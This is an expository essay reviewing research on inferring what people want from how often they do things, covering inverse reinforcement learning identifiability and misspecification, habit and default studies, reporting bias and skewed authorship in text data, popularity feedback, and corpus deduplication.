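Choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do when several fit, doesn't single out the true one here. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Any such program can also produce the behavior by running the planner on the reward function, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behavior alone. The explanations "he does it by rote" and "he wants to do exactly what he does" add almost nothing to that minimum, so they are among the simplest available. The reversed explanation is only a couple of minus signs longer than the true one. Counting the program's running time as well doesn't solve the problem, and neither does limiting the complexity of the planner alone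 or the reward function alone, because each of the first two explanations has one part that is trivially simple.

They also conjecture that the true explanation is much more complicated than the silly ones, because it would have to specify, for instance, how far an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The reversed explanation is a problem whether or not the conjecture holds, since it is about as simple as the true one in any reasonable programming language.

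The theorem matters even though nobody would build a machine that concludes commuters enjoy suffering, because ruling out that conclusion takes an assumption that has to come from somewhere other than the behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption. It would be enough to assume that people generally do better than chance at getting what they want. People make such assumptions about each other all the time, and often the same ones.

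Ruling out the masochist still leaves many ordinary explanations that imply different rewards. In one of their examples, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. If she calculates the odds from the cards, she expects to win, and she wants the money. If she judges by Bob's confident manner, she expects to lose, and she wants to flatter him because she is attracted to him. The two rewards are exact opposites, yet Alice acts sensibly in both cases. We could tell which reward she has if we knew how she reached her decision, but not from the decision alone.

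### When the learner is wrong about the person

In practice, IRL gets around the theorem by assuming a planner. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the true relationship between people's preferences and behavior is very complex, so any planner a designer assumes will be wrong to some degree. We then need to know how wrong the planner can be before the inferred reward is useless.

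*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) answers this question for the standard models, assuming unlimited data. It uses two tests of whether the inferred reward function is good enough. The lenient test requires it to have the same best policies as the true reward function, while the strict test requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

A learner that assumes people act optimally fails even the lenient test if that assumption is at all wrong. A Boltzmann learner, by contrast, passes the lenient test for anyone who, in every state, takes the best action more often than any worse one, as long as the person takes every action at least occasionally. On the strict test, it can tolerate only a wrong value of λ.

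Under the lenient result, the learner will find the best route as long as the best action is also the most common one everywhere, even if counts badly misstate how much better the bridge is than the tunnel. A habit that outlives its purpose, a default, or a missing option can break this condition.

Being wrong about a person's patience or beliefs is more dangerous. In a follow-up paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measured the error in the inferred reward on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the reward ranks all policies correctly. They proved that if the learner's discount factor γ is off by any amount, the error can reach 0.5, which they describe as very large. The same holds if the learner is slightly wrong about how actions lead to outcomes.

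Adding a loan to the driver's rewards shows how a tiny error in γ can do so much damage. He receives 990 on entering a district and pays back 1,000 one step later. If γ is 0.99, the two amounts cancel exactly, so the loan doesn't affect his route and no amount of watching him could reveal it. If γ is 0.98, the repayment counts for only 980, and the loan yields a profit of 10, which may be more than anything else on the trip is worth. A reward function that fits his behavior perfectly under the wrong γ can therefore contain a large reward that doesn't exist for him.

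Small errors in the observed behavior can also lead to the wrong conclusion. Someone who only slightly prefers one of two routes will use both about equally, so a small error in the recorded shares can make the other route look preferred.

These theorems show that large errors are possible for some reward functions, not that they are typical. Skalse and Abate suggest that ruling out some reward functions in advance may prevent them. But γ is easy to get wrong, because designers often pick it fairly arbitrarily and estimates of how steeply people discount the future vary widely.

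### When the learner is wrong about the options

A learner can have the right model of how someone chooses but be wrong about which options they were considering. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts in flashy packaging because she never noticed the cheaper, larger bag next to it. A robot that assumes she saw both will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

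They simulated this in small grid worlds where the true reward favored short routes that avoid lava. A simulated person demonstrated the best route on her own list of options, and the robot interpreted the demonstration using a different list. The mistake often did no harm, and the median loss was zero for every kind of mismatch they tried. They also proved that the losses average out to zero if the person would choose the same route from either list and each list is equally likely to be hers or the robot's.

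The loss was highest when the best route was only on the robot's list and the person's list included routes that the robot's lacked. The average loss was then 2.06, and the largest was 24.7. When the robot's list contained the best route and everything on the person's list, the average was 0.23. In the first case, the robot could conclude the opposite of the truth. Suppose the person has only two routes, both long and full of lava, and picks the slightly better one. If the robot's list leaves out the other bad route and includes several short, safe ones, the person seems to have chosen the worst option available, and the robot infers that she prefers long routes through lava.

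Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should lean toward assuming too many options, which makes this reversal less likely. That seems right for reversals, but assuming too many options can also mislead, as in the example of the office that offered salad only on Mondays.

### Biases as evidence

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that irrational people can be easier to learn from than rational ones, as long as the learner knows what kind of irrationality they have. They used simulated people, because nobody knows a real person's true reward function well enough to check what the learner infers. They started with a perfectly rational planner and introduced eight kinds of irrationality one at a time, including random error, short-sightedness, optimism and an illusion of control. In small random environments, seven of the eight had at least one setting that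 let the learner infer the reward more accurately than it could from a rational person.

Their driving simulation helps to explain this. A driver who plans well ahead merges between two other cars whether or not he cares much about speed, so his driving reveals almost nothing about that preference. A short-sighted driver who cares enough about speed tries to overtake and goes off the road. With four possible reward functions, a learner could gain at most 1.39 nats of information. It gained 0.70 from the driver who planned least far ahead and 0.004 from the one who planned furthest ahead.

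Random error can help for a similar reason. If someone always takes the better of two options, a learner can tell which is better but not by how much. The error rate shows the size of the difference if the person errs more often when the difference is small. So behavior is informative to the extent that it would have been different if the person had wanted something else. A completely fixed habit would have been the same whatever the person wanted, so a learner that knows the habit is fixed gets evidence only from the choice that started it.

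When Chan and colleagues had the learner wrongly treat biased people as Boltzmann choosers, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored the demonstrations and kept its initial guess. In one case, a short-sighted agent headed for a small reward nearby because it couldn't see a larger one farther off, and the learner concluded that the small reward must be nearly as good. Knowing the type of bias, even without knowing its strength, was usually enough for the learner to do better than it did with the Boltzmann assumption.

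Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tried to learn the type of bias from the data in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019). They give the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. She may have wanted to finish sooner and underestimated the work, or wanted to finish even later and overestimated it. To separate such explanations, they trained a neural network to imitate the demonstrator's planner, then searched for the rewards that would make the network behave as the demonstrator did.

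Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's result, they had to add assumptions. They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, and also either that the person is close to rational or that the learner already knows the true rewards for some of the tasks. They tested the method on 8,000 simulated demonstrations in grid worlds, by demonstrators who were rational, short-sighted, overconfident and so on, some with random error added. The score is the share of the maximum reward that a machine would earn by acting on what the learner inferred:

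| How the learner treated the demonstrator | Average score |
|---|---|
| Assumed perfect rationality | 67.0% |
| Assumed the Boltzmann model | 79.7% |
| Learned the planner, starting from a near-rational one | 86.4% |
| Learned the planner, with true rewards known for 7,000 of the demonstrations | 89.5% |
| Learned the planner and rewards together with no such starting point | 2.6% |

The last row is close to what we would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. Although this learner inferred almost nothing about what the demonstrators were trying to achieve, it modeled their behavior very well and predicted it better than the learner that started from a near-rational planner. When Shah and colleagues moved the walls and tested predictions of what a rational demonstrator would do next, this learner was right 72.4% of the time, compared with 63.6% for the other.

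Shah and colleagues describe their findings as mixed, because the network was a rather poor planner. With rational demonstrators, the version that knew some true rewards scored 86.9%, and replacing the network with an exact planner raised the score to 98.1%. Better networks should reduce that gap. The assumption that people plan the same way across tasks may be harder to fix. Habits are tied to familiar settings, so a planner learned from someone's commute may be a bad model of the same person in a strange city.

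### When copying is enough

A machine that only has to do what a person did, in the same environment, has little need to know the person's reward function. Abbeel and Ng (2004) showed in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that their algorithm performs nearly as well as the expert it learns from, judged by the expert's own reward function, even though it may never recover that function. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, a machine whose behavior has the same average features as the expert's will get the same total reward, whatever the weights are. Ziebart and colleagues' method has the same guarantee. For example, a self-driving car can take two people over the same bridge without knowing that one chooses it for the view and the other out of habit.

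But the machine is guaranteed only to do about as well as the person. If a driver still avoids a street because of roadworks that ended last year, a machine that copies him faithfully will avoid it too. It can improve on the driver only if it learns that he was avoiding the roadworks and has nothing against the street.

The guarantee also covers only the setting of the demonstrations. If the bridge closes, it helps to know whether the driver wanted the view, the lower toll or nothing in particular, and the average features of his past trips may not distinguish these. Skalse and Abate's 2023 paper shows that, under the standard models, a learner isn't guaranteed to find the best policies for an environment that works differently, even if its model of the person is exactly right. The problem is most serious where IRL would be most useful, since Armstrong and Mindermann list outperforming people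 and coping with new environments among the main reasons to infer a reward function instead of copying behavior.

Ziebart and colleagues meant their taxi model both to predict where a driver will go and to recommend routes. They tested it by comparing its routes with the routes drivers took, which measures how well it predicts. Testing its recommendations would require finding out whether the drivers would have wanted to take the recommended routes if they had seen the alternatives.

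## How much frequent behavior is habit, default or convenience?

In a devaluation test, researchers make the outcome of an action worthless and see whether the action continues. If it stops, it depended on wanting the outcome; otherwise something else was sustaining it, usually suspected to be habit. You can't tell this from frequency alone. A log of a hundred trips over a bridge, for example, isn't enough to tell whether the driver still has a reason to go that way.

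### Levers and popcorn

*Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* (Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2016) describes a classic experiment in which Adams trained rats to press a lever for food, then removed the lever and paired the food with illness. When the lever was returned, rats with moderate training did not press it, while rats with extensive training kept pressing. After extensive training, then, a rat's pressing was weaker evidence that it still wanted the food.

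*Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* (Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2024) reports that only one laboratory study had produced this effect in people by giving them extra training, and that two larger studies failed to replicate the result. The training in such studies may be too short to form a habit.

In *The Pull of the Past* (2011), Neal, Wood and colleagues avoided this problem by testing a habit people already had. They gave boxes of popcorn to 98 people at a campus cinema and showed them 15 minutes of trailers, supposedly to study their taste in films. Each person randomly got popcorn that was either an hour or a week old. The researchers weighed the boxes before and after, and asked people how much they liked the popcorn and how often they ate it at the movies. Another 60 people did the same in a meeting room while watching music videos.

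On average, people rated the fresh popcorn 3.6 out of 7 and the stale popcorn 2.7. People with strong popcorn habits disliked the stale popcorn as much as everyone else, but in the cinema they ate about 63% of the box whether it was fresh or stale.

In a second experiment, 89 people watched trailers in the cinema, holding the box by a handle that left only one hand free for eating. For some it was their usual hand, and for others it was the wrong one. The table shows how much the share of the box that people ate changed when the popcorn was stale, in percentage points, as estimated for three levels of habit:

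| Setting | Weak habit | Moderate habit | Strong habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, cinema | −30 | −20 | −10 |
| First experiment, meeting room | −11 | −17 | −23 |
| Second experiment, usual hand | −12 | −1 | +9 |
| Second experiment, other hand | 0 | −6 | −13 |

In both experiments, staleness put off people with strong habits more when something disrupted the habit, either an unfamiliar room or the wrong hand. (People with weak habits ate so little with the wrong hand that staleness could hardly reduce it further.)

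These results are uncertain. The ten-point drop among people with strong habits in the first experiment could be chance, but the data would also fit a drop of 20 points. The researchers recruited one group at the cinema and the other with flyers, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The 13-point drop with the wrong hand narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Some psychologists also doubt that the popcorn eaters were acting without a goal. *On How Definitions of Habits Can Complicate Habit Research* suggests that people who often eat popcorn at the movies may feel the trip is incomplete without it, so they put up with the taste. *Binary Theorizing Does Not Account for Action Control* lists other things people may enjoy about popcorn, such as the smell, the sound of chewing and having something to do. Making one of these worse leaves the rest intact. *Habits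 and Goals in Human Behavior* disagrees, reporting that habits were independent of implicit goals in direct tests.

The meeting-room result doesn't settle whether people ate out of habit or because popcorn completes a trip to the movies, since people in a meeting room aren't on such a trip. A wish for the full experience is a less likely explanation for the result with the non-dominant hand, because those people were in a cinema too, but that result is also one of the weaker ones. If the critics are right, the amount people ate does reveal a preference, but for popcorn as part of an evening out and not for its taste. When Neal and colleagues asked 22 people in a pilot study why they ate popcorn at the cinema, 17 said because it tasted good.

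### Past reward or past repetition

There are two main accounts of what a habit stores. In the first, it stores past reward. *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* describes people choosing actions by their long-run value in a given setting, even if that value no longer matches what they currently need. A simple version keeps a running average *V* of how well an action has turned out:

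*V* ← *V* + α(*r* − *V*),

where *r* is the latest reward and α, between 0 and 1, sets how fast the average changes.

In the second account, a habit stores only past repetition. *Habits without values* presents a model of this kind, in which taking an action strengthens it directly, without any record of how it turned out. *Using recurrent neural network to estimate irreducible stochasticity in human choice behavior* spells out a version of the rule. Each action has a habit strength *H*, which changes after every choice:

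*H* ← *H* + α(1 − *H*) for the action the person took,

*H* ← *H* + α(0 − *H*) for the actions the person didn't take.

Reward doesn't appear in this rule. Suppose a woman starts ordering pizza because the office salad is limp, and α is 0.1. After 20 pizzas in a row, the strength of her pizza habit, *H*, rises from 0 to 0.88. If the pizza then gets worse, each bad lunch lowers *V*, but *H* keeps rising as long as she keeps ordering it. *H* falls only when she orders something else, and ten salads in a row would lower it from 0.88 to about 0.31.

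She might order those salads because she also acts on goals. In *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*, Miller, Ludvig and colleagues combine a habit system with one that tracks value. The habit system learns from every action, including those the value system chose, so a sensible decision that someone repeats often enough becomes a habit. In their simulation, action A brought a reward half the time and action B never did, until their reward rates swapped after 1,000 trials. The value system soon favored B, but the habit system kept favoring A until long after the swap, when the simulated agent was choosing B more consistently.

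Adams's rats fit both accounts, because pressing the lever had never brought them food that they already associated with illness. The popcorn eaters could taste with every handful that the popcorn was stale, which should have lowered its stored value. Their persistence fits the repetition account a little better, although a stored value that is a slowly changing average could also explain 15 minutes of eating.

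How we should interpret a log depends on which account is right. If habits store reward, a frequent habit is a real but outdated record of what worked for the person. If they store repetition, the behavior is frequent partly because it was frequent before, as with the commuter who mostly repeated the previous day's trip.

### Evidence for a bias from repetition

Several recent studies support the repetition account. Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, reanalyzed seven datasets from 594 people. In most of them, people learned by trial and error which of three responses went with each of several pictures. They avoided repeating mistakes when they had only a few pictures to learn, but largely lost this ability with six. In two of the datasets, errors late in learning six pictures were more often ones people had made before. The model that fit best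 combined a short-lived memory for outcomes with a slow process that strengthened whichever response a person chose, right or wrong.

The slow process can't learn which response is correct, and in Collins's simulations it performed at chance by itself. It did well when combined with memory, because memory made enough early choices correct for repetition to reinforce them. This may be why habits seem to follow reward, and why counts of a behavior are so often a decent guide to its value, even if the habits behind them aren't sensitive to value.

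In *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure*, Wagner, Frölich and colleagues (2026) had 60 people press keys over two days, with 0.6 seconds for each response. In some blocks, the targets followed a repeating sequence of 12 positions, which people weren't told about. Sometimes two targets appeared, and they were supposed to choose the one more likely to earn a point. They did so 84.7% of the time overall, but less often when the sequence led to the worse target and more often when it led to the better one. Models that counted past repetitions fit these choices better than models based only on reward. About half the participants seemed to weaken the habit's influence when it conflicted with their goal.

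Repetition may also change what people value. Wagner, Wolf and Kiebel (2025), in *Action repetition biases choice in context-dependent decision-making*, studied 351 new participants and data from another 350. In a typical task, people repeatedly chose between A, which paid off 70% of the time, and B, which paid off 50% of the time. In separate rounds, they chose between C, which paid off 70% of the time, and D, which paid off 20% of the time. When people in such experiments then choose between A and C, they often prefer C, although the two are equally good. One explanation is that people pick C more often while learning because it is more clearly better than its alternative. Across the datasets, people tended to place a higher value on options they had repeated and to feel less uncertain about them. Someone who saw only the final choices would be right to conclude that people preferred C,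 but wrong to conclude that they chose it so often because it was better than A.

Nebe and colleagues tested repetition more directly by varying how often people chose an option separately from how much reward it gave. One of their tasks had no rewards. Choosing an option more often during training led to stronger habits in a later test. But they found no sign that the measures from their six habit tasks captured the same thing, and no link between those measures and people's reports of their habits in daily life. Repetition does seem to bias choices, but these experiments don't show how strongly it affects everyday ones such as lunch orders.

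### Defaults and saved effort

A default can make a behavior common before any habit has formed. Guests at the Danish conferences each filled in one lunch form, so repetition can't explain why most of them ended up with whichever lunch was the default.

In *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task*, Legler, Cuevas Rivera and colleagues (2025) studied how people respond to a default they see hundreds of times. Seventy people moved a character around a grid, trying to collect a target number of points in four moves. They had six seconds to complete one of 36 possible sequences of moves. The researchers highlighted one sequence as a default and told people roughly how many points it would give. It was among the best sequences in 43.75% of the 320 rounds, but people used it in 54% of them, and 66 of the 70 used it more than any other. The default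 could earn a bonus in half of the rounds, but people still used it 52% of the time when there was no bonus.

Much of this was probably convenience. Nobody can compare 36 sequences in six seconds, and 22 participants said they used the default when it came close enough to the target and otherwise looked for something else. On average, people earned about 81 of a possible 100 reward points per round, compared with about 50 for random play. They reasonably preferred not to search, but a learner that counted their moves might conclude that they liked this particular path across the grid.

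People may also read a default as advice. Legler and colleagues highlighted the sequence partly to show keen participants that a less than perfect answer was acceptable. A conference guest may assume that the organizers preselected the lunch that suits most people, or the one they would like people to eat. Someone who follows a default for this reason is making a judgment about whoever set it rather than about the option itself. If people follow a default because they read it as advice, far fewer should follow it once they learn that it was chosen by a coin toss.

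Repetition also seems to have affected people's choices. Legler and colleagues modeled the chance of choosing a sequence as its expected reward, raised to a power, multiplied by a term that grew each time the person used the sequence. This is the base-rate formula again, with a base rate built up by the person's own choices. This model predicted behavior better overall than one with a fixed preference for the default. It was the best model for 27 of the 70 people and did about as well as the alternatives for the rest.

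The raw counts give much weaker support. Use of the default rose only from 53.3% in the first half to 55.2% in the second, which could be chance. The 27 people were grouped together because the repetition model fit them best, so their rise from 46.2% to 51.6% isn't independent evidence.

### A third to a half

Wagner, Frölich and colleagues cite estimates that between a third and a half of human behavior is habitual. Habits can still reflect preferences, so that share of a log shouldn't be discarded. Brushing one's teeth is a habit, and most people would endorse it if asked. These estimates therefore don't measure how much habitual behavior would stop if people reconsidered it, as a devaluation test does. The experiments on defaults don't provide that figure for everyday life either, because people's use of a default depends on what the alternatives are and how hard they are to reach.

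### Habits and the true self

In *Habit and Identity*, Verplanken and Sui (2019) looked at how well the frequency of a behavior matches what people see as their true self. They asked 90 students to rate 80 behaviors, such as donating to charity, wearing what's in fashion and making sure the door is locked. The students rated each behavior from 1 to 5 for how often they did it, and again for how much it reflected who they really were. The researchers calculated the correlation between the two sets of ratings for each student. A correlation of 1 would mean the ratings had a perfect positive linear relationship, and 0 would mean they had no linear relationship.

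Students with higher correlations also tended to have higher self-esteem and to be more focused on their ideal selves. In a second study, the correlations were stronger when people had to say which values each behavior served. The match between frequency and true self therefore depends partly on what people are thinking about when they rate the behaviors, and also on which behaviors are listed. Verplanken and Sui chose behaviors to represent ten kinds of value, and a list with more habits like nail-biting might well have produced lower correlations.

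Earlier studies, which Verplanken and Sui review, found very different correlations for different behaviors:

| Behavior | What researchers compared it with | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Past choice of transport | Identity | 0.02 to 0.07 |
| Eating fruit | Personal importance | 0.06 |
| Donating blood | Identity as a blood donor | 0.22 |
| Drinking alcohol | Drinking identity, measured indirectly | 0.36 |
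| Eating vegetables | Personal importance | 0.49 |
| Healthy eating | Health-conscious identity | 0.69 |
| Binge drinking, among students | Binge-drinking identity | 0.69 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that a straight-line relationship with the other accounts for. That share is nearly half for binge drinking, about 5% for donating blood and next to nothing for transport, so how often someone takes the bus may indicate very little about who they think they are. The studies used different measures, so small differences between rows don't mean much, but the range is too wide for any single rule about what we can infer from frequency.

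Even a high correlation isn't evidence of endorsement. A student can see himself as a binge drinker and wish that he weren't. Verplanken and Sui also mention a study in which students wrote hourly reports of what they were doing. If anything, it linked habits to negative self-evaluations and to behavior that mattered less for personal goals. (Philosophers also dispute whether a person's idea of their true self should have any special authority.)

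The correlations don't show whether the value or the habit came first. Someone who values health may start eating well until it becomes a habit. But as Verplanken and Sui point out, people may also notice what they often do and infer that it's important to them. A man who has taken the bridge for years may therefore say he prefers it. If a designer surveyed him to check what his driving log seemed to show, his answer would agree with the log, but it wouldn't be independent evidence because he based it on the same hundred trips.

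### What observers make of repetition

Gershman and colleagues tested whether people allow for habit when they predict what someone else will do. They showed 264 adults a map on which a commuter took the shortest route home, either twice or eight times. A new shortcut then opened, and the participants predicted which way he would go. Of those who had seen two trips, 94% expected him to take the shortcut, compared with 86% of those who had seen eight.

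The participants adjusted in the right direction, but probably not by enough. Gershman and colleagues compare these predictions with research on virtual mazes, in which most people missed half of the available shortcuts after nine repetitions. The comparison is rough because a virtual maze differs from a commute. The participants did better than a standard IRL learner that described routes only by their length. Eight trips along the shortest route would raise the probability that this learner assigned to the commuter wanting short routes, and therefore to his taking the shortcut.

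The participants then learned that the commuter had kept to his old route, and explained why he had done so. Among those who had seen eight trips, 57% used words such as "habit", "routine" or "autopilot", compared with 43% of those who had seen two. Some may have based their predictions on something other than habit, since eight trips could also suggest that he liked the route.

Gershman and colleagues told another 51 people outright that a commuter named Bob might miss the shortcut out of habit, and asked how likely he was to take it after various numbers of days. People thought Bob was more likely to stay on his old route the more days he had commuted. But they still put the chance of his staying on it below 50% after 20 days, and their estimates seemed to level off at around 50% even when he had driven the same way for 100 days.

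## What decides how often something appears in a dataset?

How often something appears in a dataset depends on what people think is worth writing down, who writes, what they have seen others write down, and how often people copy the records. Bob's 100 trips home would leave 100 records in a traffic log, but perhaps only one on a neighborhood forum, where he once complained about roadworks.

### What people bother to write

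Everyone breathes, but people rarely write about it because it is so obvious, as *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) notes in explaining reporting bias. The usual reference for this bias is a 2013 paper by Jonathan Gordon and Benjamin Van Durme. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from this line of research, in which the words "people murder" are more likely to occur together in text than "people breathe". A model that estimated how common activities are from word counts alone would rank murder above breathing.

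The expected number of reports of an event is the number of times it happens multiplied by the probability that someone reports it. Suppose an office kitchen serves 990 decent lunches and 10 with a hair in them. If the staff post about one in 200 of the decent lunches and eight in ten of those with a hair, there will be about five posts about decent lunches and eight about hairs. Hairs turn up in 1% of the lunches but about 60% of the posts. Someone who has only the posts can't tell how much of that share is due to how often hairs turn up and how much to how often people report them.

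How often people mention a behavior is a poor guide to whether they approve of it. Most people who write about murder are against it, and hardly anyone posts that a colleague paid for his own lunch, because everyone expects him to. When a behavior is rare in text, it may be rare in life, or people may approve of it so widely that they see no need to mention it.

Wording affects the counts too. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) points out that "The coin landed on Heads" and "Heads" can describe the same event, so the probability a language model gives each string reflects how people express themselves. The model's probabilities for heads and tails should match the coin's only if the text makes clear that someone always reports the outcome.

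Kamath and colleagues used image captions to test whether a large enough corpus eventually includes everything. They drew on the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation, in which speakers try to give as much information as the listener needs and no more. A person who sees a cat to the left of a dog will usually write "a cat and a dog", because "left of" would suggest that the position mattered. People also rarely say how many cats there are, which animals are absent, or that a ball in the air will come down.

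The researchers searched four sets of captions for words that express position, number, negation and time. They then checked samples of 100 matches by hand, since "right of" also turns up in "right of way". The table gives their estimates of the percentage of entries that really contained each kind of information:

| Text | Position | Number | Negation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION, captions from the web | 0.1 | 1.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
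| COCO, captions by annotators | 3.7 | 10.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Training data for the model LLaVA-1.5 | 4.7 | 6.0 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Training data for the model Molmo | 2.2 | 16.8 | 3.2 | 0.3 |

LAION has billions of captions, and the word "black" alone appears in 3.2% of them. Open models that learned from such data scored 54 points below people on average on multiple-choice tests of the four skills. Larger models, more data, and captions translated from other languages did not solve the problem. More captions don't supply the missing information if the people writing them leave out the same things. The models tested are not the strongest available today, so the gap in scores may be much smaller in current systems.

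Changing the instructions did help, because annotators could already see details such as the number of cats and wrote them down when asked. For the same pictures, the instructions used for the LLaVA and Molmo data produced two to three times as many mentions of number and position as COCO's. Kamath and colleagues also wrote instructions that led annotators to include negation and time, and further training on the resulting text improved a model's reasoning.

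### Who writes

In the lunch log, 20 people who order pizza 40 times each would produce four times as many entries as 200 colleagues who order one salad each. Online text is often about as lopsided. *The Tip of the Iceberg*, a preprint on social media and public opinion, describes how a small minority of users writes most of the political content across platforms, periods and cultures, while most users read without writing.

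Lee, Neumann and colleagues (2025), in *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content*, asked people what share of Reddit accounts had posted a severely toxic comment, meaning one that software predicted nine in ten people would find hateful, aggressive or disrespectful. Kumar and colleagues had earlier found that 3.1% of active accounts had done so at least once in 18 months. Across three studies with 1,090 Americans, the average guess was a little over 40%. In the second study, participants were good at identifying the comments the software had classified as toxic, but they still guessed 45%.

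The 3.1% of accounts that were toxic wrote a third of all content on Reddit, including content that wasn't toxic. That is about 16 times as much per account as everyone else. People in the first study guessed that toxic accounts wrote 38% of the content, so they seem to have had a fair idea of how much these accounts write, but they thought there were far more of them.

The size of the error depends on the definition of toxicity. If a comment counts as toxic when the software predicts that half of people would object to it, the share of accounts rises from 3.1% to 33.1%, which is closer to what participants guessed. But participants had read the strict definition, so their guesses were still wrong.

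These figures don't show that prolific writers are more toxic per comment. Suppose every comment has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being toxic. Someone who writes ten comments has a 1% chance of posting at least one toxic one, and someone who writes a thousand has a 63% chance. The accounts with at least one toxic comment would then mostly belong to prolific writers, even though everyone behaved the same way.

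To find out whether heavy writers are more hostile, researchers have to compare rates per comment. Kim and Noh did this in *Disproportionate Voices* (2026), using 260 million comments from 2008 to 2020 on Naver News, South Korea's largest news platform. On average, the most active tenth of commenters wrote half of the comments, and the least active 40% wrote 15%. Kim and Noh used a language model to classify a 1% sample of comments from each of several groups. Among comments by the most active 1% of users, 45% were uncivil and another 15% were hateful toward a social group. For the least active 40%, the figures were 33% and 6%. The classifier can miss coded insults, and the data contain only the most visible comments on widely read articles, but Kim and Noh also found more hate among more active users when they used four other language models.

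Volume and tone therefore shift the data in the same direction. The heavy writers also tend to be the same people from month to month, with 64% of those in the top tenth one month still there the next. Reading more comments from the following month improves the estimate of what this group writes but adds little about anyone else.

Oswald, Schulz and Lorenz-Spreen (2025) studied people who stay silent in *Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment*. They recruited 520 Americans through Reddit, randomly assigned them to six private groups, and gave them 20 political issues to discuss over four weeks. Only 331 wrote anything. People who saw the discussion as toxic or disrespectful were more likely to stay silent, but among those who did write, the ones who saw it as toxic wrote more. This pattern could make a conversation look more acceptable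 to its members than it is, because some of those who dislike the tone post nothing. The findings are correlational, since the researchers measured these perceptions during the discussions.

They also paid participants in two of the groups $2 for each day on which they wrote a serious comment, and the gap between heavy and light writers narrowed. Reminders to be civil had no such effect in two other groups. Some of the silent participants evidently had something to say but needed more incentive to write it.

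Frequent writers may deserve more weight, because they may care more or know more. Rasmussen, Osmundsen and Petersen (2026), in *Political engagement and online political hostility among American X/Twitter users*, linked surveys to 9.25 million posts from 2019 to 2021. More hostile users posted more often and had more followers, but they also tended to be more interested in politics and to know more about it. A designer who discounted these users would therefore discount some well-informed people. Still, it would be hard to justify giving someone 16 times as much weight just because they wrote 16 times as much.

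Readers who mistake the amount of content for the number of people producing it can also misjudge what other people approve of. In their third study, Lee, Neumann and colleagues found that Americans underestimated how much other Americans shared their wish for less harmful content. People who learned the true figures for toxic accounts made this mistake less. They had been inferring an injunctive norm (what people approve of) from an inaccurate estimate of a descriptive norm (what people do).

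### Popularity that feeds itself

A count can also affect later choices. The best-known test is the Music Lab experiment, which Salganik, Dodds and Watts published in 2006 as *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. On a website with 48 songs by little-known bands, 14,341 participants could listen to songs and download the ones they liked. Some saw no information about other people's choices. The rest were split into eight separate groups, and each participant saw how often earlier members of their own group had downloaded each song. Every group started from zero with the same songs, so differences between the groups' download counts couldn't come from the music.

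When people could see the counts, popular songs became more popular and unpopular songs less so, and success became harder to predict. Both effects grew when the researchers made the influence stronger. Quality still mattered somewhat, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the songs in between.

A simple model shows how far this process can go without any difference in quality. Two equally good songs start with one download each, and every new listener picks a song with probability equal to its share of the downloads so far. For *n* listeners, any particular sequence of choices with *k* downloads of the first song has probability *k*!(*n* − *k*)!/(*n* + 1)!, whatever the order. There are *n*!/[*k*!(*n* − *k*)!] such sequences, and multiplying the two gives

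P(*k* downloads) = 1/(*n* + 1).

Every split is equally likely, so after 1,000 listeners there is a 40% chance that one of the two identical songs has at least 80% of the new downloads. If the listeners had chosen independently, a split that uneven would practically never happen. Waiting for more listeners doesn't help, because the shares settle near whatever level the early choices led to, but starting again from zero does, which the eight groups made possible.

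*Leading the Herd Astray* describes a follow-up with 12,207 participants in which the researchers reversed the chart, so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. But the very best songs eventually recovered, so listeners weren't simply following the chart.

Following other people's choices can be sensible, because many downloads are some evidence that a song is good and nobody has time to listen to everything. But if a listener downloads a song because 500 others did, that download adds very little to the evidence that the song is good. A learner that treats it as an independent opinion makes the same mistake as one that counts each of a commuter's repeated trips as a new decision.

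Feedback can also affect who keeps writing. In the Reddit experiment, Oswald and colleagues found that people whose earlier comments received more upvotes tended to comment more. Approval from readers may therefore increase the number of some kinds of comments, although the readers who vote may not be typical of those who don't.

### Copies

Copying can add thousands of records to a dataset without anyone making a new choice. In 2021, researchers found a 61-word English sentence that appeared 61,036 times in C4, a widely used corpus of web pages. The sentence is garbled advice about wedding design ("brilliant ideas would be perfect if it can be applied in real") that presumably very few people have ever endorsed.

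Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, found exact repeats using a suffix array. They joined the whole corpus into one long string and sorted every position in it alphabetically by the text that starts there. For the word "banana", the sorted list is "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na", "nana". Passages that start with the same text end up next to each other, as "ana" and "anana" do, so a computer can find repeats by comparing neighbors instead of comparing every passage with every other. They removed repeats of at least 50 tokens, which are the words and parts of words that a language model processes.

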